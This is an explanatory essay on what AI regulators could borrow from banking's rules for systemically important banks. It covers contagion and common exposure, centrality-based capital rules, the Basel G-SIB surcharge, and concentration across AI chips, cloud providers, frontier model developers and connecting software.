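# Regulating the hubs of frontier AI: what can be borrowed from the regulation of systemic risk in banking

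## Hubs in banking and in AI

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads, or strikes many parties at once, so that a whole system stops working. Economists developed the idea for banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators began to place extra requirements on a few highly connected institutions, on the theory that the failure of one would damage many others. About 30 banks worldwide must now meet an internationally agreed requirement of this kind. Each is a hub, meaning an institution, provider or component on which unusually many others depend, directly or indirectly.

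AI has hubs too. Many applications run on models from a few developers. Some of those developers rent their computers from a few cloud companies, which buy most of their chips from even fewer suppliers. The question is which tools for regulating bank hubs have a working counterpart for AI hubs, and what drawbacks those counterparts would have.

Economists and lawyers do not always mean the same thing by "systemic risk". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collects the financial definitions. An often-cited one, by George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott, contrasts breakdowns in an entire system with breakdowns in its parts. A later one, by Steven Schwarcz, describes losses spreading along a chain of institutions or markets. In the EU's AI Act, the term refers mainly to the dangers of the most capable models, although the legal definition also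 includes spread and reach. Hacker and colleagues object that research on finance has emphasized interactions between the parts, not the properties of any one part. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be dangerous even with ten users, whereas a mediocre model would be a hub if every hospital's scheduling software depended on it. Regulators wrote the rules for bank hubs to address that kind of dependence, and the rules may do little to reduce the risk from the weapon.

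### Who owes whom

A bank lends out money that mostly belongs to other people. For example, a bank, A, might have loans worth 100, funded by 80 from depositors, 15 from a second bank, B, and 5 from A's owners. The 5 is A's capital, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. A has lent out its capital along with the rest, so it isn't held as cash.

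If A's borrowers default on 4, the owners lose 4 and everyone else still gets paid. If they default on 12, the owners lose their 5 and the creditors lose the other 7. Suppose that depositors are repaid first, so that B bears the whole 7, and that B has capital of only 4. Then B fails too, and the remaining 3 falls on a third bank, C, which had lent to B. C has capital of 6, so it survives and no other bank fails.

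This spread of failure from one party to the next along their links is called contagion. The example also shows why regulators care so much about capital. If A's owners had put in 12 instead of 5, they would have lost everything, but B and C would have lost nothing.

A's owners have little reason to put in 12, because they can lose no more than they invested but keep any profit. Of the 12 that A's loans lost, A's owners bore 5, B's owners bore 4 and C bore 3. Economists call harm to others an externality when the party causing it does not pay for it. Not all of the 7 borne by others strictly counts, because B chose to lend to A and could have charged a higher interest rate for the risk. But C never dealt with A, nor did the shopkeeper who lost a credit line when B closed, and A compensated neither of them. The more parties a bank can harm in this way, the further the loss its owners consider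 falls short of the loss to everyone, and a hub can harm more such parties than other banks can.

Banks can also fail together without owing each other anything. Suppose three banks have never done business with one another, but each has half its assets in the same type of mortgage bond and capital equal to 5 percent of its assets. If the bonds lose 12 percent of their value, each bank loses 6 percent of its assets, which is more than its capital, and all three fail together. This risk would not appear even on a complete map of who owes whom. It is called common exposure, which means that many parties depend on the same thing, so one fault hits them all at the same time.

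The two mechanisms call for different protection. Under contagion, extra capital at A shields B and C. Under common exposure, extra capital at one of the three banks saves only that bank. Sounder bonds, or less reliance on one type of bond, would help all three. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, compare the situation to an ecosystem without diversity, where a small change in chemistry or climate can bring down the whole system.

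Real crises mix the two, and outsiders may not see the hub until it is in trouble. Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of AIG, an insurer that had become highly connected by 2008. Even firms that had contracts with AIG could not see most of its exposures, and they rushed to close their positions when it ran into difficulty.

The same researchers list five sources of systemic risk in finance. Two of them, leverage and liquidity mismatch, concern the balance sheet. Leverage is heavy reliance on debt relative to the owners' money. Liquidity mismatch occurs when a bank's creditors can demand their money at once but the bank cannot sell its assets quickly. The other three are common exposure, interconnectedness and a lack of substitutes for a critical service. These three can arise without anyone owing money, which makes a comparison with AI possible but is also a first reason to doubt that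 money-based remedies will carry over.

### The AI supply chain

*Big techs' AI empire*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, divides AI into five layers: hardware, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and applications. A foundation model is a large AI model on which many different applications are built. Training data matters less than the other layers for the study of failures, because a finished model keeps running if a data supplier disappears. The shared software that connects applications to models should take the place of training data in the list.

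The chip layer is the most concentrated. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to manufacture chips that other companies design, and Nvidia is the leading designer. Each of the three holds over 80 percent of its segment, according to *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, for ordinary chips as well as AI chips, reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) estimates that Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power. The OECD note's higher figure for Nvidia covers only graphics processors (GPUs),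 so it leaves out the chips that Google designs for itself.

Cloud companies put the chips into data centres and rent out the computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon Web Services had 26 percent of a $168 billion market, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to Synergy Research Group data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined share of 61 percent was almost unchanged from a year earlier, although the market had grown by 55 percent. Their share may be larger in the rental of basic computing infrastructure, the segment that matters most for AI. Gambacorta and Shreeti put it at nearly 75 percent, on older data.

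Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable foundation models, are harder to rank. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* shows that the number of language model developers grew from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Eight of them offered the best performance available at some price, but developers tended to stay in that group for only a few months. Surveys conflict on which developer leads among business customers. The venture capital firm a16z found that OpenAI received about 56 percent of large companies' spending on models. Menlo Ventures' *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share* puts Anthropic first in mid-2025,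 with 32 percent of business use, ahead of OpenAI with 25 percent and Google with 20 percent.

The surveys differ in date and in what they measure, and each firm has invested in the developer it ranks first, so neither ranking deserves much trust. But the hubs are the same in both surveys. In Menlo Ventures' figures, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together hold 77 percent. The 100 technology chiefs in a16z's survey expected the same three to hold 89 percent in 2026, according to projections in EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*.

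Few users ever see the software that connects AI models to applications. It includes libraries that put an application's request into the form a model expects, gateways that route requests to one model or another, and connectors that let a model read files or operate other programs. Concentration in this software has hardly been measured. The OECD's table of market segments has no entry between foundation models and applications. Market share would be a poor guide, because much of this software is free, and a component with no revenue can still be used in thousands of products. CUDA, the software that Nvidia built to run AI workloads on its own chips, is a well-documented hub at a lower layer. Jackson and Hogg describe how it became in effect the industry standard.

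Applications are the most numerous layer, but only a few of them are hubs. Cecchetti and colleagues cite reports that ChatGPT has over 900 million weekly users, which makes it a hub regardless of what other companies build on OpenAI's models.

These layers overlap and depend on one another. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A serious fault at one of these cloud providers can therefore affect the developer's customers, even those who have no contract with the provider.

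The layers are also linked financially. Jackson and Hogg mention a $300 billion contract under which Oracle provides computing power to OpenAI, and an agreement that obliges Nvidia, through 2032, to buy any capacity CoreWeave cannot sell. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would suffer a loss much like B's in the banking example. Contagion can therefore spread in both directions, with losses of service passing from supplier to customer and financial losses passing from customer to supplier. Bank regulators have long experience with financial losses, but most worries about AI hubs concern losses of service.

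### Four ways an AI hub can fail

Failure has a fairly definite meaning for a bank: it cannot pay what it owes. The failure of an AI hub can mean an outage, a shared flaw in a model, a security breach or the withdrawal of the service. These failures differ in how they spread and in what would limit the damage.

An outage is temporary, and its harm depends on how long it lasts and on substitutability, meaning how quickly and cheaply users can replace the provider. An outage at a cloud company can spread by contagion, first to a developer that rents computing there and then to the applications that use the developer's models. Two of those applications, such as a bank's help desk and a hospital's note-taking tool, don't pass the outage to each other and have only a common exposure to the developer and the cloud company. A more reliable cloud would protect both applications, whereas a backup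 at the hospital would protect only the hospital.

When many users rely on the same flawed model, it keeps running but makes the same error everywhere. Hacker and colleagues describe a leading language model with a systematic bias that distorts hiring, lending and content moderation at once. Because nothing visibly fails, the harm can build up for a long time. Switching to another provider may not help, since models trained on similar data can have the same weakness. When users do find out, Cecchetti and colleagues expect some of them to react abruptly, and in financial markets a sudden loss of trust in a widely used model could set off a run. The harm comes almost entirely from common exposure, so the picture of banks falling like dominoes is least useful for this kind of failure.

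A security breach may not interrupt the service. Gambacorta and Shreeti point out that a provider holding critical infrastructure and data for many others is an attractive target. An intruder might copy customers' data, steal the model, or tamper with connecting software so that each application installs the altered version with its next update. Breaches differ from outages for purposes of regulation because spare capacity, though a good defence against downtime, does not prevent theft, and restoring the service does not undo it.

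Withdrawal means the provider stops serving some or all of its customers, possibly for good, even though the technology still works. Insolvency is one possible cause. Cecchetti and colleagues add adverse court decisions, for instance over copyright in training data, and the OECD brief mentions export controls and selective access to the best models. The speed of the damage varies greatly by layer. If Nvidia stopped selling chips, existing data centres would keep running and the effects of the shortage would build over months, but if a developer switched off access to its model, applications without a replacement would stop within seconds. Open-weight models are a partial exception because their developers have published the parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can keep running a copy.

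Only the insolvency case closely resembles the failure that bank capital is meant to prevent. A developer with twice the capital would be less likely to go bankrupt, but its model could still have the same flaw.

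## Why extra requirements on hubs can cost less than uniform ones

Bank capital, spare data centres and security audits all provide protection at a cost. A regulator can demand only so much protection before the costs outweigh the benefits, so it matters where it goes, and the case for putting more of it at the hubs is mostly arithmetic.

Suppose a banking system consists of one hub and nine small banks, each with a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year. A small bank's failure costs society 1, while the hub's failure costs 10 because it causes other banks to fail. One unit of protection halves a bank's chance of failing, from 2 to 1 percent. This reduces the expected loss by 0.01 if the unit is spent on a small bank and by 0.10 if it is spent on the hub.

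With no protection, the expected loss is 0.38 a year. A uniform rule of one unit per bank costs ten units and halves the loss to 0.19. The single unit at the hub accounts for 0.10 of that reduction, and the other nine units together account for 0.09. A regulator who protected only the hub would therefore get more than half the benefit for a tenth of the cost.

If each further unit halves the hub's failure probability again, the best use of ten units is to put four at the hub and one at each of six small banks. The hub's second unit reduces the expected loss by 0.05, the third by 0.025, the fourth by 0.0125 and the fifth by only about 0.006, which is less than the reduction from a first unit at a small bank. This allocation leaves an expected loss of about 0.13, against 0.19 when the uniform rule uses the same number of units.

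### The price of protecting a hub

These calculations assume that protecting a hub costs no more than protecting a small bank, which is rarely true of capital. If the hub has ten times the assets of a small bank, raising its capital by 1 percent of assets takes ten times as much money. If halving the hub's failure probability therefore costs ten units instead of one, it still saves 0.10, but that is only 0.01 per unit. This is the same as for a small bank, so targeting the hub no longer has an advantage.

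The general rule is

saving per unit of cost = p × r × D / c

where p is the probability that the bank fails, r the fraction by which the measure cuts that probability, D the damage from a failure and c the cost of the measure. If damage and cost both grow in proportion to size, size cancels out. If the hub's failure costs 30 instead of 10, a unit of cost saves 0.03 at the hub, three times as much as at a small bank, even at the higher price. The argument for targeting therefore needs damage to grow faster than the cost of protection.

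The argument also requires that hubs are not already much safer than everyone else. In the original example, extra requirements on a hub with a failure probability of 0.2 percent would offer no advantage, since the lower probability would offset the tenfold damage. The IMF's *Are Banks Too Large* (2014) gives some support for this condition in banking. It attributes most systemic risk, measured as banks' expected capital shortfall in a crisis, to large banks. Large banks with complex organisations or a lot of market-based business created especially high systemic risk but were not individually riskier. In the formula, D was high while p was ordinary, so a supervisor who checked only the soundness of each bank would have no reason to single them out.

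Some costs of protection fall on the wider economy. *Efficient or systemic banks* (Goel, 2024) models an economy in which large banks benefit from economies of scale but can do systemic harm when they fail. In the model, capital rules improved welfare by changing the mix of bank sizes. But rules that gave all banks the same leverage, default rate or expected loss from default did worse than the best rule, because efficiency and danger both vary with size.

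Equalizing expected losses across banks is roughly the right goal when protection costs the same at each bank. In the example above, the best allocation of ten units leaves an expected loss of 0.0125 at the hub and 0.01 or 0.02 at each small bank. But if the hub costs ten times as much to protect, the cheapest way to reduce the total expected loss leaves the hub with about ten times the expected loss of a small bank and the same failure probability.

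In this respect, extra requirements may suit AI hubs better than banks. Correcting a flaw in a model costs about the same whether a thousand customers or a million rely on it, while the damage from the flaw grows with the number of customers. Spare computing capacity is more like bank capital, because backing up twice the traffic takes about twice the chips.

### Whether damage outgrows size

Large banks fail too rarely for anyone to measure directly how damage grows with a bank's size, so *Size and complexity in model financial systems* (Arinaminpathy, Kapadia and May, 2012) uses a simulation inspired by May's earlier models of ecosystems. In the simulation, trouble spreads from bank to bank through unpaid debts, through falling prices of assets that several banks hold, and through hoarding, in which nervous banks keep their cash and stop lending to one another. The simulation also includes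 a general level of confidence, which drops as banks get into trouble. This drop makes later shocks more severe.

The researchers' central version had 200 banks, eight of them large. They made one bank fail and followed the consequences. When a large bank failed, the whole system had a more than 16 percent chance of collapsing, according to Princeton University's *In financial ecosystems, big banks trample economic habitats and spread fiscal disease* (2012). When a small bank failed, the system never collapsed, and the chance that more than three other banks would fail was below 2 percent.

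A more concentrated version drew on US data from early 2011, when 1.4 percent of banks controlled 79 percent of the assets. Three of its 200 banks were large, each 250 times the size of a small one. The failure of a large bank was even more catastrophic in this version. Failures of small banks hardly affected the system until all the small banks had failed.

When the researchers diversified large banks by letting them hold twice as many types of assets as small ones, the large banks survived hard times for longer, but their eventual failure could do more widespread damage. Before the 2008 crisis, regulators looked mainly at the first effect. As May explained, they let big banks hold proportionately smaller reserves than small banks because they reasoned that bigger holdings would be more resilient.

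Arinaminpathy and colleagues concluded that tougher capital requirements for large banks than for small ones can make the system more resilient, and recommended that large banks hold more than their proportional share of capital. The direction of this result deserves more trust than its magnitude. Kapadia warned that the models "aren't set up to make quantitative estimates", so the 16 percent figure is not a forecast for any real banking system. The simulation supports the claim that doubling a bank's size can more than double the damage from its failure. But the large banks in the simulation were also the well-connected ones, so it can't show whether a regulator should look at size or at connections.

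### Measuring connections

Centrality is a number for how well connected a member of a network is. The simplest version counts direct links. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if bank i owes money to bank j, and 0 otherwise. Then the number of banks that would be directly exposed to a failure of bank i is

kᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

where Σⱼ means the sum over all banks j.

This count includes only a bank's direct creditors, so it leaves out any failures beyond them. Suppose banks P and Q each owe money to two others. P's creditors are savings banks that have borrowed from no other bank, while Q's are dealers that each owe money to fifty banks. P and Q both have a count of 2, but only Q's failure could spread beyond its creditors, to as many as a hundred more banks.

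Eigenvector centrality includes these later steps by making each bank's score depend on the scores of its creditors:

vᵢ = (1/κ) × Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Centrality can be calculated by repetition, even though its definition looks circular. Every bank starts with a score of 1, and each round replaces a bank's score with the sum of its creditors' scores. After one round, P and Q both have 2, the savings banks have 0 and each dealer has 50. After the second round, P has 0 and Q has 100. In a real lending network, where debts also run in loops, the scores eventually settle into fixed proportions and all grow by the same factor, κ, in each round. The fixed proportions are the eigenvector centralities. Search engines have ranked websites by a similar method.

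### Moving capital without adding any

*Centrality-based capital allocations* (Alter, Craig and Raupach, 2015) tested whether such scores would help a regulator of the German banking system. Germany's central bank keeps a register of loans above €1.5 million, and the loans between banks formed a network of 1,764 banks with 22,752 links. The median bank owed money to two others, while 30 banks each owed money to at least 100.

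The researchers kept total capital constant, because adding capital everywhere would have made the system safer under any rule. Their benchmark gave each bank enough capital, Kᵢ, to cover the losses on its own loans in all but one year in a thousand. They then took a share β of this from every bank and redistributed it according to a centrality score Cᵢ:

new requirement = Kᵢ × (1 − β + β × s × Cᵢ)

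The constant s keeps the total unchanged. A bank with almost no centrality loses the share β. No bank's capital could fall below what it needed to cover its own losses in 99 years out of 100.

Each simulated year began with losses on loans to companies and households. These losses were correlated, so many banks could lose money at once. Banks failed if their losses exceeded their capital, and their failure could set off contagion through loans between banks. The researchers added up the bankruptcy costs, which were 5 percent of a failed bank's remaining assets plus losses from hurried sales. They chose this measure because bankruptcy costs are a loss to society, whereas a default partly shifts money from one party to another.

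Under the benchmark, expected bankruptcy costs were €1,008 million. The best rule, based on eigenvector centrality, moved 12 percent of capital and cut these costs by 14.6 percent, to €861 million. The table gives Alter and colleagues' results for this score and six others, each with the share of capital that worked best for it.

| Score used to redistribute capital | Best share to move | Saving in expected bankruptcy costs |
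|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector centrality | 12% | 14.6% |
| Closeness (all banks a failure could reach, with nearer ones counting more) | 24% | 10.7% |
| Number of banks it borrows from | 8% | 9.6% |
| Total borrowing from banks | 8% | 9.1% |
| Number of banks it lends to | 2% | 1.3% |
| Total assets | 2% | 1.0% |
| Total lending to banks | 0% | 0.0% |

The benchmark already required more capital of banks with larger and riskier loan books, and adjusting it further for total assets saved almost nothing. The direction of the links between banks mattered far more. A bank that has borrowed from many others can hurt them by failing, whereas a bank that has lent to many others is mainly at risk from their failures. For AI, this suggests counting the customers who depend on a provider rather than the suppliers it depends on.

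The best-performing score also ignored the size of each loan. A version of eigenvector centrality weighted by the amounts owed saved only 8.0 percent. But the register had already left out small loans, so this result doesn't show that regulators could find hubs by knowing only who depends on whom, without knowing how much.

The savings came at the expense of small banks. The best rule cut required capital by 12 percent for most banks, and more of them failed than under the benchmark, even counting failures from contagion. Total costs fell because the banks that survived were the ones whose failure would have been most expensive. Contagion losses dropped sharply, while losses from the initial shocks rose slightly. Once the rule moved more than about 15 percent of capital, those initial losses rose steeply and total costs rose with them. In the worst years, when costs exceeded €780 billion,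 the distribution of capital made no difference because almost all of it was gone.

A regulator could object that the public will not accept more bank failures in exchange for a safer system. The objection is weaker against a rule that adds capital at the hubs without changing other banks' capital, but such a rule also costs more. The 14.6 percent figure is for one country in one quarter, early 2011. The researchers used the same model to find the best share to move and to measure the saving, so a rule chosen in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

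Chinese data give some independent support for ranking banks by centrality. *Systemic Importance and Risk Characteristics of Banks* simulated the failure of each of 149 Chinese banks in turn. The ten whose failure did the most damage were essentially the ten with the highest scores on a version of PageRank, a relative of eigenvector centrality. When either of the top two failed, every other bank defaulted. The match between the two rankings suggests that a simple score can stand in for a full simulation. But both rankings came from the same network, so the match can't confirm that the simulation resembles a real crisis.

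### Fewer connections or smaller losses

A more recent simulation appears to give a larger benefit. In *Dynamic Spatial Treatment Effects and Network Fragility*, Kikuchi (2025) studied 156 large banks in 28 countries and measured the fragility of their network by its algebraic connectivity, which is zero for a network in separate pieces and rises as the network becomes harder to split. Kikuchi interprets a high value as fragility, on the grounds that shocks spread faster through a tightly connected network.

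The proposed rule starts from a uniform capital requirement of 8 percent and adds more for banks that keep the network connected. In one version, 73 of the 156 banks had to hold more than 8 percent, the average requirement rose to 9.8 percent, and connectivity fell by 33.1 percent. Extra requirements for the 30 largest banks raised the average further, to 11.2 percent, but reduced connectivity by only 16.3 percent.

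If one accepts the measure, this is evidence against choosing hubs by size. It doesn't show that targeting beats a uniform rule, because the average requirement rose from 8 to 9.8 percent, giving the targeted system more capital than the one Kikuchi compared it with. A fair test would have included a uniform requirement of 9.8 percent. The rule also put nearly half the banks above the baseline, which is far more than a handful of hubs.

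Kikuchi estimated unknown loans between banks from each bank's total exposures, which tends to spread links evenly and may blur the hubs. The reported connectivity of 7,151 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's definition. Under that definition, no link can have a weight above 1, so the connectivity of a symmetric network of 156 banks could not exceed 156.

Even a correct calculation would not show whether lower connectivity means smaller losses. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) found that the effect of connectivity depends on the size of the shock. When shocks are small enough, a densely connected network is more stable because many banks share each loss. When shocks exceed a certain size, the same links spread the damage and make the system more fragile. A rule that cuts connectivity by a third could therefore make large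 crises milder and small ones worse. Kikuchi's comparison of capital rules contains no estimate of losses that would show whether the rule reduces them overall.

Banks have little reason to solve the problem themselves, because of the externality described earlier. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, banks consider how their failure would affect their immediate creditors, but not the rest of the network.

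### When the cheapest rule favours large firms

Even if damage spreads from the hubs, the cheapest safe arrangement does not always demand more of them as they become more connected. *Measures of Systemic Risk* (Feinstein, Rudloff and Weber, 2015) gives a counterexample. It fixes the level of safety that a regulator wants and then looks for all combinations of capital that achieve it.

Their model had 10 large firms and 90 small ones with random debts to one another. Every firm also owed money to the rest of society. The researchers accepted a combination of capital levels if, in the worst 1 percent of cases, society received, on average, at least 90 percent of what the firms owed it. Many combinations passed because capital at large firms can partly replace capital at small ones.

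The researchers then raised the probability that one large firm owed a debt to another from 10 to 60 percent and changed nothing else. This made the system riskier, so for any given level of capital at the small firms, the large firms needed more than before. But the safe combination with the lowest total capital now had less capital at the large firms and more at the small ones. A regulator who always minimized total capital would have lowered the requirement for the large firms, rewarding them for creating the risk.

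A second comparison shows the size of such a shift, although links in other parts of the network changed too. In a network where the large firms were more densely connected, the lowest-cost requirement fell from 25.1 to 21.6 for each large firm and rose from 1.3 to 2.1 for each small one. Total capital rose from about 366 to 405. Each large firm still held about ten times as much capital as a small one.

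The result makes sense because the cheapest combination depends on how much capital at small firms one extra unit of capital at a large firm can replace. That amount can fall even as the damage a large firm causes rises. Similarly, in the formula for the saving per unit of cost, a large D helps little when r is small.

The best requirements also depend on how cost is defined. In the denser of those two networks, suppose a regulator minimised the sum of the requirements for one large firm and one small firm, ignoring that there are nine times as many small firms. The large firms would then need no capital and each small firm would need 6.6, for a total of 592 instead of 405.

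Feinstein and colleagues also found a case that favours targeting. In a model with 10 large, 90 medium-sized and 200 small firms, capital at the small firms made no difference to how much the others needed. A uniform requirement would have imposed a cost on the 200 small firms without allowing the others to hold any less capital.

### What a regulator needs to know

A map of the links is the obvious requirement, but it is not clear how accurate it must be. *The price of complexity in financial networks* (Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues, 2016) showed that small errors about who has contracts with whom can lead to large errors in the estimated probability of a systemic default. In contrast, *A dynamic approach merging network theory and credit risk techniques* inferred individual loans using only each bank's total lending to other banks and total borrowing from them, and found that its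 results depended only weakly on which of the possible networks it used.

Both findings can be right if ranking the hubs takes less information than estimating how likely a collapse is. A regulator may be able to choose which firms to target using only their totals, but may need more detail to decide how much protection is enough. Banks report their totals, but a regulator would have less information than that about much of the software that connects AI models to applications.

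Mistakes in picking the hub are tolerable under some rules and harmful under others. In the example with one hub and nine small banks, a unit of protection at a randomly chosen bank saves 0.019 on average. A regulator with a better than one-in-ten chance of picking the hub will therefore do better than a uniform rule, provided that the other banks keep the protection they have and extra protection costs the same at every bank. Mistakes do more harm when the regulator moves a fixed amount of capital between banks, because some banks lose protection. When Alter and colleagues redistributed capital according to how much each bank had lent to other banks, expected costs rose no matter how much they moved.

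The regulator also has to predict how hubs will respond. George Sugihara, a theoretical biologist quoted by Princeton University, expected tougher rules for large, highly connected banks to work like a tax and to help smaller competitors. That would be welcome if it made the system less dependent on a few firms. But a bank could also lower its score by borrowing through an intermediary that the regulator does not watch, which would hide the risk without removing it. Alter and colleagues assumed a fixed network. They expected real banks to adjust whatever characteristics a rule measured, but left the effect on the 14.6 percent to future research.

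## How the capital surcharge on global banks works and what it has done

Bank regulators adopted a capital surcharge, which is extra capital that a bank must hold because its failure would damage others. They can apply it without a map of who owes whom. The Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors from the major economies, sets the international version. Regulators call the banks that must meet it global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs.

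The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* measures a bank's importance by the damage its failure could do to the world's financial system and economy (D in the earlier formula for the saving per unit of cost) and leaves out the probability of failure (p). The committee chose a list of indicators over a network model because it considered the list simpler and more robust.

### From thirteen figures to a percentage

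Every year, supervisors collect 13 figures from each bank in a sample that includes the world's 75 largest. The figures belong to five categories, and each category counts for 20 percent of the score:

score = 10,000 × Σᵢ wᵢ × (xᵢ / Xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the bank's value for indicator i, Xᵢ is the total for all banks in the sample, and wᵢ is the indicator's weight. The score is therefore the bank's weighted average share of the sample, in hundredths of a percent.

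The sample's total exposures were €112,282 billion at the end of 2024, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. An invented bank with total exposures of €2,246 billion would have a 2 percent share. The other shares in the table are invented too.

| Category | Indicator | Weight | Bank's share | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% | 2% | 40.0 |
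| Cross-border activity | Claims on other countries | 10% | 4% | 40.0 |
| | Debts to other countries | 10% | 3% | 30.0 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms | 6.67% | 2% | 13.3 |
| | Debts to other financial firms | 6.67% | 3% | 20.0 |
| | Securities the bank has issued | 6.67% | 2.5% | 16.7 |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients | 6.67% | 1% | 6.7 |
| | Payments | 6.67% | 3% | 20.0 |
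| | New shares and bonds sold for issuers | 3.33% | 4% | 13.3 |
| | Trading volume | 3.33% | 2% | 6.7 |
| Complexity | Derivatives agreed outside exchanges | 6.67% | 5% | 33.3 |
| | Assets without an observable market price | 6.67% | 3% | 20.0 |
| | Securities held for trading or sale | 6.67% | 4% | 26.7 |

The points add up to 286.7, which the committee rounds to 287. A bank becomes a G-SIB at 130 points. From there, the Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* assigns a surcharge to each bucket of 100 points. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies, publishes the list of G-SIBs each November. The last column below gives the number of banks in each bucket in 2026, from 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

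| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

The invented bank is in bucket 2, so it must hold extra capital equal to 1.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Risk weighting counts a safe government bond for little or nothing and an ordinary company loan at about its full value. If the bank's risk-weighted assets are €800 billion, the surcharge is €12 billion, on top of the capital that every bank needs. Only common equity, the shareholders' own money, counts towards it. A bank that falls short can keep operating, but it must limit its dividends and agree with its supervisor on a plan to rebuild the capital.

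The committee designed the top bucket to be empty at first, so that the largest banks would face a steep increase in their surcharge if they kept growing. If a bank enters that bucket, the committee will add a sixth above it with a surcharge of 4.5 percent. Supervisors can overrule a bank's score, but only in exceptional cases and with evidence about the damage its failure would do.

None of the 13 indicators measures how many parties depend on a bank or includes links beyond its direct creditors. In the German simulation described earlier, using a score that did both saved more than using total borrowing alone.

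The substitutability category has the closest counterpart in AI. In 2013 the committee found that it raised the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody more than intended, so the committee capped scores in the category at 500. Each category counts for a fifth of the total, so the cap limits its contribution to 100 points. A firm that handled all the world's payments but did little else would stay below the cut-off of 130 unless supervisors intervened. Many AI hubs resemble that firm more than they resemble a large bank, so a regulator who copied the Basel weights could miss them.

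An increase in the surcharge also comes about two years after the data it is based on. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), published in November, used figures from the end of 2024, and any increases take effect on 1 January 2027. Reductions normally apply at once. *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (Walker, 2026) reported that the November 2026 list raised BNP Paribas's surcharge to 2 percent and lowered that of the Japanese bank MUFG to 1 percent. On the same timetable, BNP Paribas has until January 2028 to meet the higher requirement.

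A two-year delay does little harm in banking, where the same 29 banks have been on the list three years in a row. It would do more harm in AI, where the leading developers change much faster.

### The second US score

The Basel surcharge is a minimum, and countries may exceed it. The resulting differences have added to complaints that banks do not compete on equal terms, according to *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (2026). The United States requires its eight G-SIBs to calculate two scores, each of which sets a surcharge, and to meet the higher surcharge.

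Method 1 is the Basel score. Method 2 drops substitutability and adds short-term wholesale funding, which is money from other financial firms and large investors that they can withdraw quickly in a crisis. It also multiplies a bank's amounts by fixed coefficients instead of measuring them as shares of a global total. *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk* (Migueis and Peirce, 2025) lists all the coefficients. Every $100 billion of total exposures adds 4.4 points, while $100 billion of assets without an observable market price adds 161. For short-term funding, the bank divides a weighted amount by its risk-weighted assets and multiplies by 350, so a ratio of 20 percent adds 70 points.

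The surcharge under Method 2 starts at 1 percent for a score of 130 and rises by half a percentage point for every further 100 points, reaching 5.5 percent at 1,030. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, justified charges of this size in 2015 with an argument about expected impact. It compared each hub with a reference bank, a large bank just outside the rule, and asked how safe the hub would have to be for the expected damage from the two to be equal:

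p_H × D_H = p_R × D_R

The left side is the hub's probability of failure times the damage that failure would do, and the right side is the same product for the reference bank. If the hub's failure would do five times as much damage, it should be one-fifth as likely. As in the earlier example, this rule requires too much of hubs that cost more to protect.

The Federal Reserve used past losses at large banks to work out how much capital a given probability of failure requires. Suppose the record shows that the chance of losing more than a given share of risk-weighted assets halves with every additional 1.5 percentage points. Then

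surcharge = 1.5 × log₂(D_H / D_R)

Five times the damage requires 2.3 halvings, or about 3.5 percentage points of extra capital. Ten times the damage requires 5 points rather than 7, because each doubling of damage adds 1.5 points. The actual scale instead adds the same amount of capital for every 100 points of score. With these invented loss figures, the two scales would match only if damage doubled with every 300 points of score.

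The surcharge depends heavily on the choice of reference bank. If the Federal Reserve had picked one whose failure would do half as much damage, every surcharge in this example would be 1.5 points higher. The evidence on very large losses is also limited, because they are rare and government rescues reduced some of those on record. The equation could apply to any hub, including a cloud company, but the AI industry has no comparable record of failures from which to calculate how much protection would make a failure five times less likely.

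### Whether banks became less systemic

A surcharge can make a hub sturdier and give it a reason to become less central. That incentive should be strongest just below a threshold, where a little growth would raise a bank's capital requirement by half a percentage point, or just above one, where shrinking a little would lower it by the same amount.

Migueis and Peirce, economists at the Federal Reserve, tested this with annual data on 40 banks from 2013 to 2021 (276 observations). They treated a bank as close to a threshold if its score was within about 5 percent of it, and compared the growth of its indicators with the growth of other banks' indicators in the same year. They found no significant effect on the total score or on SRISK, an estimate of how much capital a bank would lack in a future crisis.

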